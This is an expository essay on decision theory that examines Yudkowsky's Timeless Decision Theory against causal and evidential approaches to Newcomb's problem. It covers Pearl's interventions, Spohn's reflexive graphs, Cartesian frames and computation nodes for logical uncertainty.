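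Yudkowsky proposes saying that choices *determine* outcomes rather than *change* them. He points out that people already think this way about the past. A person can't now change what she ate for breakfast, but nobody concludes that she didn't choose it. Nor does anyone excuse a murderer because his decision can no longer be changed. If a past choice is still a choice even though it is fixed, it is hard to see why a fixed future choice would not be.

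This refutes one common argument for two-boxing, that the player cannot change what is in the box. In that sense, she can't change what she will eat tomorrow either, yet what she eats still depends on her choice. But a causal theorist can argue for two-boxing without the word "change", by saying that dropping a glass causes water to spill, whereas taking one box does not cause a million dollars to be there. *Timeless Control* keeps this distinction, since it treats cause and effect as relations between events within a single history. CDT's formula depends on those relations, so the better argument for two-boxing is unaffected.

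### Control and Gardner's prime number

Two-boxers also say the player has no control over the box. Yudkowsky treats control as a relation between two subsystems, one of which controls the other. Nothing can control a subsystem whose future-in-isolation never changes. But a thermostat can control the temperature of a room even if the laws of physics fix everything that both will do. Control requires more than change, because the ground changes an egg that smashes on it without controlling the egg. Yudkowsky doesn't say exactly what else control requires.

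Self-control is a harder case for this definition. When Mary controls herself, no outside force acts on her, so the future-in-isolation of Mary as a whole stays the same. Yudkowsky suggests that she feels she has changed her future because her prediction of it has changed.

In 1974 the science writer Martin Gardner published a version of Newcomb's problem that makes it especially clear that the prize is already fixed. As Yudkowsky reports it, the opaque box becomes transparent and holds a piece of paper with a large whole number on it. The player wins $1 million if the number is prime, but she cannot test whether it is. The Predictor chose a prime number if and only if it foresaw that she would take that box alone. Gardner remarks that no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime.

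Yudkowsky agrees, and adds that nobody can change their own decision either. Whether the number is prime is the output of a fixed computation, and so is the player's choice, given her beliefs and her exact method of deciding. She treats the choice as open because she doesn't yet know how her deliberation will come out. The number therefore can't be irrelevant to her just because it is fixed.

The player's choice correlates with whether the Predictor wrote down a prime or a composite number, but the example doesn't require her to have power over arithmetic. The number 91 is composite (7 × 13) and 97 is prime, whatever anyone chooses. A causal theorist can still point out that her deliberation produces her decision but not the number. So although Gardner's version undermines the appeal to fixity, it doesn't show that she controls the prize.

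### Earlier arguments of this kind

The computer scientist Gary Drescher reasoned like this before Yudkowsky. His book *Good and Real* (2006) tried to reconcile genuine choice with a mechanical, perhaps deterministic, universe. In a passage that Tom Clark quotes in his 2006 review of the book, Drescher describes choice as a mechanical process in which an agent considers what would happen if it took each action, then picks one according to its preferences among the results. He compares denying that the agent made a choice, on the grounds that the outcome was already settled, to denying on the same grounds that a motor exerted force. According to Clark, the book also argues that an action can be a means to something it does not cause. Drescher calls this link a "subjunctive means-end relation".

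Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* gives a simple example set in a deterministic universe. The universe has property P at a given moment if and only if the laws of physics lead from its state at that moment to Drescher's right hand being up a billion years later. If Drescher wants the universe to have had property P a billion years ago, he need only raise his right hand now. Doing so neither changes the past nor causes anything in it, but it would be foolish to keep his hand down just because the past is fixed.

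Drescher applies this to Newcomb's problem. The player takes one box if and only if the earlier state of the universe leads to her taking one box. The Predictor has examined that state, and puts the million in the box if and only if the state leads to her taking one box. So she can take one box for the sake of the million, just as he can raise his hand for the sake of P.

However, these steps also seem to apply to the chewing-gum problem. Suppose the gene always caused gum-chewing, and nothing else caused it. A person would then chew if and only if her past led to chewing, and her past would lead to chewing if and only if she carried the gene. By the same reasoning, she should refuse the gum. Blocking this conclusion requires a theory of what would be true if she acted differently. Drescher acknowledges that a convincing argument needs such a theory and says that his talk does not provide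 one.

The idea of securing an outcome without causing it is older still. The philosopher John Leslie (1991) imagined a universe with two halves, in which his exact double does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he can throw a stone appropriately in his own. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it worked just as well as true causation. He found hints of the idea in David Lewis's 1979 work, though Lewis did not accept the conclusion.

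### Does removing the boundary make the theory simpler?

The first of Yudkowsky's three reasons is that a theory should keep its ontology, the kinds of thing it takes to exist, as simple as possible. A world without a Cartesian boundary contains only ordinary events, which have causes, whereas a boundary adds a second kind of thing, acts that come from outside the world.

Yudkowsky's own account of causal graphs weakens this reason. In the sidewalk graph, no arrow leads into "season", which means that whatever causes the seasons affects the sidewalk only through the variables in the graph. A causal theorist can likewise draw her own act without incoming arrows and without believing that it is uncaused, so her ontology is no larger than Yudkowsky's. Her model may also be much simpler to use, as Savage's one-egg world is.

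The same account does show that an act's hidden causes can safely be left out only if they are independent of the other hidden causes in the graph, as the Markov condition requires. Human decisions often violate this condition. An experimenter testing whether wetting the sidewalk affects the rain may keep putting off the trial until the rain stops, accidentally creating a correlation. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments with a coin or a pseudo-random program, partly because their own choices might depend on how ill each patient looks. Yudkowsky concludes that every clinical trial already relies on treating human decisions as caused.

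In Newcomb's problem the condition fails by design, because the Predictor has studied the causes of the player's choice. This is a better argument than the one from simplicity, because it identifies a specific mistake that comes from leaving the agent out. But it doesn't yet count against CDT, because a causal agent ignores the causes of an act only when she compares options, not when she predicts.

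### Bob and the thousand games

Yudkowsky's second reason concerns this change of method. Bob, a causal decision theorist, watches the Predictor correctly predict a thousand games. When the next player takes only the opaque box, Bob confidently expects it to hold a million dollars. On his own turn, he reasons that the Predictor has left his opaque box empty because he is a causal decision theorist, and that he would get nothing if he took only that box. To reach this conclusion, he deletes the arrows that lead into his own choice in the causal graph. Yudkowsky asks why Bob uses one graph for a thousand other people and a different one for himself, when the first has predicted every game correctly.

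A causal theorist can reply that Bob has only one graph and uses it to answer two questions: what to expect on learning that someone took one box, and what that person's choice to take one box would cause. Yudkowsky himself counts it a virtue of causal graphs that we can use a single graph to answer both kinds of question. He also grants that a causal agent who knows his own decision correctly predicts that he will leave with $1,000.

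Bob also gives the same answers for other people. Suppose that Carol, another committed two-boxer, has just left with $1,000. If asked what she would have received by taking one box, Bob says "nothing", as he does about himself. Now suppose Bob loses his memory of the game and sees that he is holding only the opaque box. He will expect it to contain a million dollars, as he would if he saw Carol holding only that box. For everyone, including himself, he predicts winnings by conditioning on what the person does and evaluates options by intervening.

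This reply relies on a clear sense of what *would* happen if someone chose differently, and causal theorists admit that this needs work. In *Why would you do that?*, Wolfgang Schwarz says that two-boxing is clearly right but worries about how exactly to spell out CDT, which needs an account of what else would be true if one chose each act.

*Two-boxing is irrational* challenges Bob on this point. An undecided player who trusts the Predictor can reasonably say that he would get a million if he took one box, but he has no reason to say that he would get nothing. This is a fair criticism of Bob's reasoning as Yudkowsky presents it, because Bob concludes that the box is empty only by assuming that he will take both. But the dominance argument needs only the claim that the box's contents would be the same whichever act he chose, which one-boxers reject.

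Yudkowsky has another argument against causal agents who don't know what they will do. Suppose the Predictor has filled the opaque box in 63 of 100 past games, and an undecided causal agent puts the chance that his box is full at 63%. He may press a third button, which takes both boxes and bets $100 that the opaque box is full, returning $500 if it is. He presses it because he expects the bet to gain him 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. But the Predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes, so the opaque one is empty and he loses his $100. To avoid this, he has to predict his own decision before he makes it. Bob can do that, since he knows which act his theory recommends, and he would turn the bet down. So the argument doesn't show that Bob treats himself as an exception.

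The second reason therefore fails against a careful causal theorist. Bob differs from a one-boxer in his method of evaluating options, which cuts an act off from the reasoning that normally produces it. Yudkowsky objects to that method more directly. If the Predictor works by simulating Bob exactly, then Bob is imagining a world in which one computation gives two different answers. That objection may be right, but it concerns how to imagine an act that does not happen. A person can describe herself exactly as she describes others without accepting it.

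### The anvil

Yudkowsky's third reason, which he considers the most important, is that the Cartesian boundary does not exist. If an anvil falls on a person's skull, it smashes through the brain that is doing her thinking, and nothing marks where the world stops and the thinker begins. He prefers a description without the boundary because it is closer to the truth. He associates this ideal with the phrase "the view from nowhere", which he credits to Ernest Nagel, though it comes from a 1986 book by Thomas Nagel. Yudkowsky notes that Nagel meant the phrase to describe something impossible.

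The factual claim is hard to dispute, but a model can leave out facts and still lead to good decisions. Yudkowsky says something similar about his own graphs when he tells readers who want objective reality to look at the diagrams of particle physics instead. He also defends models of airplanes that leave out atoms. To show that a decision theory should not separate agent from world, he has to show that separating them leads to bad decisions.

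AIXI cannot represent the destruction of its own computer. But a causal agent who starts from beliefs like those in Jeffrey's theory can believe that an anvil would crush her brain. If she sees one falling, she will step aside, because doing so causes her to survive. The anvil example is a strong objection to theories whose agents cannot have beliefs about themselves, but a much weaker one to a rule that sets some of those beliefs aside while the agent compares her options.

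### One description, several decision rules

Yudkowsky asks only that a decision theory be *compatible* with a grand-system view, and he prefers such a description only "all else being equal". Jeffrey's theory already meets the requirement, because it treats acts as propositions about the same world as its other propositions. An agent can combine such a description with the simple evidential rule, the causal rule or TDT's rule, and each rule gives a different pair of answers to Newcomb's problem and the chewing-gum problem. An argument for the description alone therefore doesn't show which rule is right.

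Yudkowsky similarly writes that someone may use the graphs he introduces for TDT to work out probabilities without adopting TDT's rule for choosing. Drescher accepted much of the same reasoning about choice in a mechanical world, but he described the theory in *Good and Real* as a modified form of evidentialism.

Even a complete description of the universe leaves this gap. Of the acts open to the agent, a full history contains only the one she performs. To decide, she has to compare it with the others, and the history does not determine what else would have been different if she had performed one of them. EDT, CDT and TDT use different rules to determine this.

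## Reasons to keep a boundary

A causal theorist compares an agent's options by treating her act as if it came from outside the model. Yudkowsky regards this as a leftover from Cartesian thinking. Other writers hold that causal reasoning, deliberation or everyday scientific modelling depends on some division of this kind between agent and world.

### Interventions need an outside

Judea Pearl's *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* (2009) ties causation to a boundary. Pearl gave it as a lecture in 1996 and later printed it as the epilogue to his book *Causality*. It discusses a puzzle raised by Bertrand Russell. People say that force causes acceleration and not the reverse, but nothing in the equation "force = mass × acceleration" puts the force first. Russell concluded that science could do without the idea of a cause.

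Pearl answers with a circuit of two parts. A multiplier doubles the input X to give Y, and an adder adds 1 to Y to give Z:

Y = 2X

Z = Y + 1

To see what happens if someone sets Y to 0 by hand, we replace the first equation, Y = 2X, with Y = 0. The second equation, Z = Y + 1, then makes Z equal 1, and X stays as it was. The original pair can also be written as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1. This is the same algebra, but it describes a circuit that runs the other way, from Z to X. Setting Y to 0 in that circuit means replacing Y = Z − 1 with Y = 0, so X becomes 0 and Z can have any value. The two circuits differ only in how they respond to interference, so an observer who never touches them would find the same relations among X, Y and Z in both.

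Pearl imagines Russell asking how there can be two models when all the equations of physics together make up just one. Pearl concedes that in a model of the entire universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing distinguishes the manipulator from what she manipulates. Scientists avoid this by carving out a piece of the universe and treating the rest as background. Which piece they choose determines what counts as a cause. Pearl shows this with a drawing by Descartes of a person's eye, brain and hand. If we carve out the object in front of the person, the movement of the hand causes a light ray to change its angle. If we carve out the brain, the light ray causes the hand to move.

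Ignoring the causes of an act is also often correct. Governments have changed taxes in response to the economy, so past tax changes are evidence of the conditions that prompted them. An official who wants to know what a tax cut would do should compare policies under the same conditions. Pearl says the official must therefore cut the link from the economy to taxes, even though that link helped produce her data. Otherwise, she might blame tax cuts for the recessions that led to them.

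Yudkowsky agrees with Pearl that a causal diagram of the whole universe, including every possible experimenter, would make just one prediction, and that nobody could step outside it to intervene. But he draws the opposite lesson. Real agents are inside the universe, so he prefers a decision theory that can describe them as part of it.

Pearl's own examples support part of this reply. He says that the theory of gravitation lets us predict what would happen to the tides if the gravitational constant suddenly fell, although nobody could stand outside the universe and lower it. To calculate such an effect, we need a set of separate mechanisms, so that we can alter one on paper and keep the others. A model that includes the agent can also have this structure. Pearl's argument shows that an agent has to alter something in the model to compare her options, but not that she has to alter her physical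 act.

Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour trace the dispute over Newcomb's problem to whether the act is an intervention. As Schwarz describes their proposal, everyone should use Jeffrey's formula with ordinary conditional probabilities, and EDT and CDT disagree only about this question.

On this proposal, the facts seem to count against two-boxers, because the Predictor succeeds by studying the causes of the player's choice. Two-boxers could reply that the player must reason *as if* her choice had no causes, whatever she believes. The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn give a reason why any deliberating agent might have to reason this way.

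### Predicting one's own act

Levi's slogan is that "deliberation crowds out prediction". On this view, an agent who is deciding between tea and coffee should not assign a probability to her choosing tea. Spohn's version of the view dates from 1977. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, he calls it the "no probabilities for acts" principle and derives a boundary between agent and world from it. A variable with arrows leading into it needs a probability for each combination of values its causes might take, so if the agent's model contains no probabilities for her acts, it can't contain arrows into them. Instead of a single probability distribution over everything, she has a separate one for each course of action, covering only what isn't up to her. Her acts may well have causes, but the model she uses to decide leaves those causes out.

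One argument for the principle is about betting. Many theorists define a person's probability for rain as the price she considers fair for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Suppose Ann is choosing between tea and coffee, and tea is worth $1 more to her. Someone offers her a $9.50 ticket that pays $10 if she drinks coffee. She declines, because the 50 cents she would make by buying it and drinking coffee is less than the $1 difference between the drinks. A $95 ticket that pays $100 has the same odds, but she would make $5, so she buys it and drinks coffee. Her willingness to bet depends on the net gain and on how much she likes each drink, so no single set of odds measures how likely she thinks she is to drink coffee.

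The other argument is that such probabilities would be useless. If Ann knows what each drink would be like and how much she wants it, hearing that she is 70% likely to choose tea gives her no further reason to choose either. Levi stresses in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that this is the claim he shares with Spohn. Neither holds that, without further assumptions, an agent who assigns probabilities to her options contradicts herself.

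*Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses a hypothetical case to distinguish predicting an action from deciding on it. Neuroscientists have implanted a chip in a volunteer's brain that lets them control his thoughts and so his behaviour. They tell him they plan to send him for a walk at lunchtime, and he believes them. He can now predict that he will go for a walk, but he hasn't decided to. If he had decided to, he would also have a view of his own future, but he would base that view on his reasons for walking, not on evidence that he will walk.

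Wlodek Rabinowicz examined Levi's and Spohn's arguments and concluded that people can predict their own acts while deliberating. James Joyce, who defends CDT, objects that Levi relies on a flawed account of how to measure belief. That seems right about Ann. The ticket gives her a new reason to drink coffee, so it interferes with the belief it is supposed to measure. This means we need a better way to measure her belief, but it doesn't show that she has none. Joyce also holds that beliefs about our own acts help explain how those acts come about through deliberation, though they don't justify them.

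Alan Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, argues that the principle would damage much of probability theory, because a gap would open in a rational person's beliefs every time she deliberated. For instance, the usual definition of conditional probability is

P(*x* given *a*) = P(*x* and *a*) / P(*a*)

If an agent has no probability for her act *a*, the right-hand side is undefined, and EDT can't use this definition to evaluate the act. Levi and Spohn can avoid the problem by treating conditional probabilities as basic, which Spohn in effect does when he gives each course of action its own distribution. The problem for game theory may be more serious. Game theorists often assume that each player knows that all the players, including herself, are rational. A player then knows that she won't choose an option that belongs to no rational solution of the game. Even a weak version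 of the principle, which rules out only certainty about one's own options, conflicts with this assumption.

Vavova describes the view that Hájek attacks in terms of reasoning: a deliberating agent should not take into account evidence about what she is likely to do. Yudkowsky's third button, which takes both boxes and bets that the opaque one is full, is a counterexample to this version. At his odds, the bet is worth making only if the chance *q* of a full box is above 20%. Suppose the Predictor is right 99% of the time, and the agent is *p* likely to take one box. Then

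*q* = 0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)

This exceeds 20% if *p* is more than about 19%, so a causal agent has to estimate *p* to judge the bet. An evidential agent doesn't need *p*, because pressing the button is evidence that the box is empty. So although a causal theorist might have welcomed the principle as a defence of two-boxing, they have a particular need to break it in this case.

Part of the dispute may be verbal. Liu and Price defend the principle by appeal to "transparency". If someone asks whether you believe it is raining, you check the weather rather than examine your own mind. Similarly, if someone asks what you are going to do, you consider what *to* do. They argue that Joyce accepts much the same thing under another name, since he holds that a free agent's beliefs about her own acts need not fit the evidence she had beforehand. If they are right, the two sides agree that deciding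 is not a kind of forecasting, and differ over whether the belief it produces counts as a prediction.

Even if Levi and Spohn are right, their principle supports only a narrow boundary, around the options an agent is currently considering. She can still assign probabilities to other people's acts and to her own past acts, and she can believe that her present act will have causes. The principle gives her no reason to think that her act is unrelated to the Predictor's forecast.

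### Useful models are small

Scientists rarely model the whole universe, yet they get good results. A chemist who wants to know which colours a dye absorbs gives a computer the element and position of each atom in one molecule, and leaves out everything around it. If the dye is dissolved in water, she can adjust a single constant that governs electric forces instead of adding water molecules. She represents light as an oscillating electric field and checks whether the molecule's expected energy rises. She also leaves out the instrument that would detect the absorption.

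A chemist who leaves her instrument out of a model does so for the same reason that she leaves out the water, not because she has decided that instruments are a different kind of thing from molecules. In contrast to Yudkowsky's grand-system view, this might be called a *petty-system view*. On this view, the important boundary is between what the modeller has written down and everything else, and it has nothing to do with minds. Savage's cook, whose world is a single egg, uses a model of this kind.

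Interpretations of quantum mechanics show the same contrast. In the Copenhagen interpretation, an observer measures a quantum system from outside it. Hugh Everett wanted to apply the theory to the whole universe, which leaves no room for an outside observer, and this was one motive for what people now call the many-worlds interpretation. Yudkowsky's case for TDT has a similar motive. But chemists can calculate spectra without taking a position on Everett's interpretation, just as the cook can make breakfast without taking one on TDT.

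However, models of some small problems have to include the agent. Suppose the players in a game are computer programs that can read each other's code. A model of one program's decision problem is then mainly a model of the other program, whose behaviour depends on the first. In David Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player can take a thousand dollars, and also finds a million in another box if the opponent leaves their own thousand. If both players run the same program, a player that takes the thousand finds that its opponent has too, so it doesn't get the million. This version of Newcomb's problem takes only a few lines of code, but the modeller can't leave out the decider, because the opponent runs the same program.

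Chemists can leave water out of the model because a single constant captures its effect well enough. Two-boxers similarly summarise the Predictor with a single chance *q* that the opaque box is full. One-boxers reply that one number isn't enough, since the chance is high for a player who takes one box and low for a player who takes both. In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) raise the general problem, which they trace to Savage, of what guarantees that the best act in a small model would also be best in a larger one. The petty-system view is sound advice about where to start, but it can't establish whether this holds in any particular case.

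### No agent can hold a complete model of her world

An agent inside the world also has too little memory to describe all of it. Suppose a world consists of 100 switches, 10 of which are the agent's memory. The memory can be in 1,024 (2¹⁰) states, but the world can be in 2¹⁰⁰, so the agent can't have a separate record for each one. If a simple rule produced the whole pattern of switches, the agent could store that rule, which would cover its own switches too. But working out what the rule implied would still take time and memory.

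An agent who tries to predict her own acts faces a further problem. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims that a free agent's act can't always be predicted, even with full information about her and her situation and even if she doesn't choose at random. A contrary person, for example, orders coffee when she hears a forecast that she will order tea, and tea when she hears that she will order coffee. A silent observer could know exactly what she will do, but no forecast she hears can come true, including her own forecasts, which she always hears.

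Spohn calls a model that includes every variable unmanageable and "presumably even fictitious". He also holds that a person who reflects on her state of mind can't reflect on all of it, because the reflecting is part of that state.

These limits rule out a complete model, but they are a poor reason for leaving the agent out. A boundary doesn't remove the shortage of space, since ten switches can't record every state of the other ninety either. A description that includes the agent can also be coarse. In Newcomb's problem, the player can leave out her neurons and may need only one variable for the outcome of her deliberation, linked to her choice and to the prediction.

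### Spohn's reflexive graphs

Spohn builds a model with such a variable and claims that a causal theorist should take one box. He had defended two-boxing since 1976. When one-boxers asked why he wasn't rich, he gave the usual answer that the Predictor rewards irrationality. He later found this answer self-pitying and decided that a theory of rationality must be a poor one if its defenders have to complain about their rewards.

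His argument separates a *decision*, which is a state of mind, from the *act* that carries it out. He introduces the distinction with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check your intention, and the reward doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon the scan will be over, so you will have no reason to drink. You know this now, so it seems you can't form the intention.

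According to Spohn, this reasoning assumes that you decide at noon. If you instead decide before midnight, your decision causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. The reward outweighs a few hours of sickness, so you should decide to drink. Spohn takes being decided to include refusing to reconsider, so at noon you drink without further thought.

He treats Newcomb's problem in the same way. Eells had traced the prediction and the choice to some unknown earlier cause:

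earlier cause → prediction

earlier cause → decision → act

In this graph, the player's knowledge of her decision screens off her act from the prediction, as in Eells's tickle defence, so she takes both boxes. Spohn suggests that the decision itself is the common cause:

decision → prediction

decision → act

Spohn calls this a *reflexive* graph, because the agent's own decision is in it. Every arrow stands for an ordinary cause that comes before its effect. To get from it to the graph that the agent uses to compare acts, Spohn first removes the decision. The act and the prediction had a common cause, so he leaves an arrow between them to record that they still vary together. Normally this arrow would run from the earlier event to the later one, which is from prediction to act. But the next step is to delete all arrows into the act, as CDT requires, and that would erase the connection. Spohn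 therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction:

act → prediction

He calls it a "shadow arrow". It means that the two events share a cause that the smaller graph leaves out, not that the act affects the past. He ignores the time order because a decision may have some side effects before the act and others after it. The usual rule would keep the act's connection with the later ones and drop its connection with the earlier ones, although the causal structure is the same in both cases. When the time order is ignored, one-boxing has the higher expected utility, as in EDT.

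The same procedure gives the causal answer to the chewing-gum problem. There, the gene influences the agent's decision, and the decision causes only the chewing. Removing the decision leaves an arrow from the gene to chewing, which the next step deletes, so she chews. Spohn uses smoking instead of gum, and adds a variant in which the desire to smoke causes cancer by some route other than smoking. He says a rational person in that case shouldn't even have the desire. His method therefore gives both answers Yudkowsky wanted from TDT, and it identifies a difference between the problems. In Newcomb's problem, unlike the gum problem, the agent's decision has a side effect she cares about, the prediction.

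Spohn's method also offers a compromise about predicting one's own acts. He grants his critics that agents have beliefs about what they will do, and in the reflexive graph the agent assigns probabilities to everything, including her decision and her act. But he keeps his old principle in the reduced graph, which she uses to choose, so there she assigns no probability to her act.

Spohn requires the agent to be certain of her own decision situation, so Eells's argument seems to apply again. He avoids this by removing that certainty, and everything that follows from it, before she compares her options. But Eells could fairly ask why she should set aside something she knows.

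Spohn acknowledges that timing may be the weak point of his argument. In the usual story, the player starts to deliberate in front of the boxes, after the Predictor has finished, so a decision she makes then can't have caused the prediction. He replies that a rational player was committed to one-boxing all along and only discovers this when she deliberates, much as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa before anyone asks them. This is plausible for some players. But a player who was undecided until she saw the boxes would be in Eells's graph, and under Spohn's method she should take both. His result therefore depends on when the player decided, even if the Predictor could foresee a late decision just as well as an early one.

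### Many ways to divide the same world

Spohn's two graphs divide the same situation at different places. Garrabrant and colleagues have developed mathematics for comparing such divisions. A *Cartesian frame* over a set W of possible worlds consists of a set A of acts, a set E of states of the environment, and a function that assigns a world in W to each pair of an act and a state. It generalises the decision table. Each frame is one of many ways of dividing the same worlds into an agent and an environment, and the two are always separate within a frame.

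For Newcomb's problem, let W contain four worlds: 1F, 1E, 2F and 2E. The number is how many boxes the player takes, and the letter shows whether the opaque box is full or empty. The most familiar frame is:

| | Box is full | Box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1F | 1E |
| Take both boxes | 2F | 2E |

The table that Schmidtz and Wright use, with the Predictor's success in the columns, is another frame over the same four worlds:

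| | Predictor is correct | Predictor is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 1F | 1E |
| Take both boxes | 2E | 2F |

Garrabrant and colleagues also define a way to make a description coarser by applying a function that merges some of the worlds. Here we can ignore how many boxes the player takes and keep only the letter. In the first frame, both rows become "F, E". Garrabrant and colleagues, like Savage, treat acts with identical rows as the same act, so the player has no choice about the contents of the box. In the second frame, the rows become "F, E" and "E, F". These are different acts, so at this level of description the player does have a choice that bears on the contents.

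A *morphism* relates one frame to another. From a frame with acts A and states E to a frame with acts B and states F, it consists of a function *g* that takes each act in A to one in B, and a function *h* that takes each state in F back to one in E. Writing · and ⋆ for the functions that assign worlds in the two frames, they must satisfy

*a* · *h*(*f*) = *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f*

for every act *a* in A and every state *f* in F. One example is a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway, in rain, cloud or sun, and who then discovers a third road. A morphism runs from her old frame to her new one, since she can still do everything she could before, with the same results. Garrabrant and colleagues use morphisms to define subagents, such as a department within a company, or a person who has made a commitment and so has fewer options than her earlier self.

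No morphism connects the two Newcomb frames in either direction. The first has a column that pairs 1F with 2F, the second has one that pairs 1F with 2E, and no choice of *g* and *h* can turn one pairing into the other. The second frame is therefore not just the first with options added or removed. If the Predictor never errs, we can drop the column "Predictor is mistaken" from the second frame, which leaves the player a choice between 1F and 2E. The definition of a frame permits both divisions of agent from world and gives no reason to prefer either.

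## Putting a shared computation into a causal graph

Spohn connects the player's act to the prediction through her earlier decision, so his graph fails if she decides only after the Predictor has finished. Yudkowsky instead connects the act and the prediction through the result of the calculation her mind carries out, which doesn't occur at any particular time. He first illustrates the idea with two calculators, which make no choices, and then applies it to a decision.

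### Two calculators

Two calculators were made in the same factory, and one is now in Mongolia and the other on Neptune. Each will compute 678 × 987 and display the result at 5 p.m. on Tuesday. They are too far apart for a signal from one display to reach the other in time. Beforehand, you inspect both machines transistor by transistor and satisfy yourself that they will multiply correctly, but you don't do the multiplication yourself. Someone then tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you consider the two equally likely.

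You don't know which number will appear in Mongolia, but you are sure that the same one will appear on Neptune. An ordinary causal graph can't represent both of these beliefs. It would look like this:

factory → Mongolian calculator → Mongolian display

factory → Neptunian calculator → Neptunian display

The factory explains why the machines are alike. But you have already examined both machines, so knowing where they came from tells you nothing more. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, works out what follows for a graph of this shape. Let F be the factory, Cₘ and Cₙ the states of the two calculators, and Oₘ and Oₙ their displays. The Markov condition gives

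P(Oₘ, Oₙ, Cₘ, Cₙ) = Σ P(F) · P(Cₘ given F) · P(Cₙ given F) · P(Oₘ given Cₘ) · P(Oₙ given Cₙ)

where the sum runs over the possible states of the factory. The last two factors don't mention F, so they can come outside the sum. What remains inside adds up to P(Cₘ, Cₙ), and dividing by it leaves

P(Oₘ, Oₙ given Cₘ, Cₙ) = P(Oₘ given Cₘ) · P(Oₙ given Cₙ)

On this graph, the displays are independent once you have inspected the machines. Each has a one-half chance of showing 669,186, so the chance that both do is one quarter.

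| Mongolia shows | Neptune shows | Ordinary graph | What you believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 669,186 | 669,186 | 25% | 50% |
| 669,186 | 669,168 | 25% | 0% |
| 669,168 | 669,186 | 25% | 0% |
| 669,168 | 669,168 | 25% | 50% |

Anyone who bet by the ordinary graph would lose money. She would consider 50 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the displays differ, although that ticket can never pay. She would also sell for 25 cents a ticket that pays $1 if both displays show 669,186, even though that ticket is worth 50 cents.

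Correlations produced by a hidden physical cause usually disappear once you inspect the cause. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, two envelopes contain the result of the same die roll, and one goes to Mongolia and the other to Neptune. In each place, someone rolls a second die and adds the two numbers. If the sum in Mongolia is 10, the number in the envelope is at least 4, so the sum on Neptune is at least 5. But if you open the envelopes first, you learn nothing more about the sum on Neptune from the sum in Mongolia. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an exception from quantum physics, in which the measured spins of two distant particles are always opposite and no local common cause screens off one from the other. The calculators' correlation doesn't depend on quantum effects. Their displays remain correlated for you after a complete inspection because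 the fact you are missing isn't a physical fact about either machine's present state.

Two devices can also give matching answers without coming from the same factory. Altair imagines Mayan engineers who multiply 758,439 by 990,452 with cords and pegs, while cartographers in Song Dynasty China do the same with an automated abacus. Their civilisations have had no contact for thousands of years, and the devices have little in common. Still, anyone who knows that both devices work will expect them to give the same answer.

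### Probabilities for a fixed number

Yudkowsky treats the one-half in this example as a description of our ignorance. Some statisticians would object to it because the product of 678 and 987 is a fixed number, which either is 669,186 or isn't. Yudkowsky replies that most of what we call random is fixed in the same way. If a barrel holds 30 red balls and 10 white ones, we give a 75% chance to drawing red because we don't know which ball will come out, even though the positions and collisions of the balls may already determine it.

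He also argues that a person who has to act needs such a number. Suppose you must choose between two gambles. In one, someone shoots you if the product is 669,186. In the other, someone shoots you unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, so you have a 15 in 16 chance of being shot. A sensible person who hasn't done the multiplication takes the gamble on the product. The product is 669,186, so she would die, but it was still the better choice given what she knew.

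This is *logical uncertainty*, or uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Thinking can remove it without any new observation. Here, 8 × 7 is 56, so the product must end in 6, which rules out 669,168. Someone who notices this now knows what both displays will show, though she has learned nothing new about the transistors in either machine.

### Adding a node for the answer

Yudkowsky's remedy is to add a node for the unknown product itself, with an arrow to each display. This is a *computation node*, a variable that stands for the unknown output of an abstract computation. In an early summary, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, he describes such nodes as standing for "the unknown outputs of known computations". If we call the new node Oₚ, the whole graph consists of six equations:

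| Equation | What it describes |
|---|---|
| F = f₁(u₁) | the factory, given background conditions u₁ |
| Cₘ = f₂(F) | the state of the Mongolian calculator |
| Cₙ = f₃(F) | the state of the Neptunian calculator |
| Oₚ = f₄(u₄) | the product of 678 and 987, given your uncertainty u₄ |
| Oₘ = f₅(Oₚ, Cₘ) | the Mongolian display |
| Oₙ = f₆(Oₚ, Cₙ) | the Neptunian display |

The functions are deterministic, so u₁ and u₄ contain all the uncertainty. The "error term" u₄ represents your even odds between two numbers, not any unreliability in multiplication. Since u₁ and u₄ are independent, the graph satisfies the Markov condition.

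We can check that it also gives the right probabilities. Once you know that both calculators work, each display simply shows the product. To get the chance of any pair of displays, take the two possible products in turn, and multiply the probability of each by the chances that the displays would then show those numbers:

- both show 669,186: ½ × 1 × 1 + ½ × 0 × 0 = ½
- Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune 669,168: ½ × 1 × 0 + ½ × 0 × 1 = 0

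The other two cases mirror these, so the results match the last column of the earlier table.

The product and the two displays are separate variables because, as Altair points out, one of the machines might have a faulty carry mechanism. Suppose your inspection shows that the Neptunian calculator always swaps the last two digits of its answer. You should then expect the displays to differ, and the graph gives this result if we change only f₆.

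The node also handles machines that err at random. Suppose a calculation gives either 17 or 18, and you consider these equally likely. Three calculators each have a 90% chance of showing the right answer, and otherwise show the other number. Their errors are independent. If two show 17 and one shows 18, the odds in favour of 17 are

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9

so 17 is 90% likely, and a fourth calculator has an 82% chance of showing it. A doctor reasons in the same way from several unreliable tests to a hidden disease, and from the disease to the next test.

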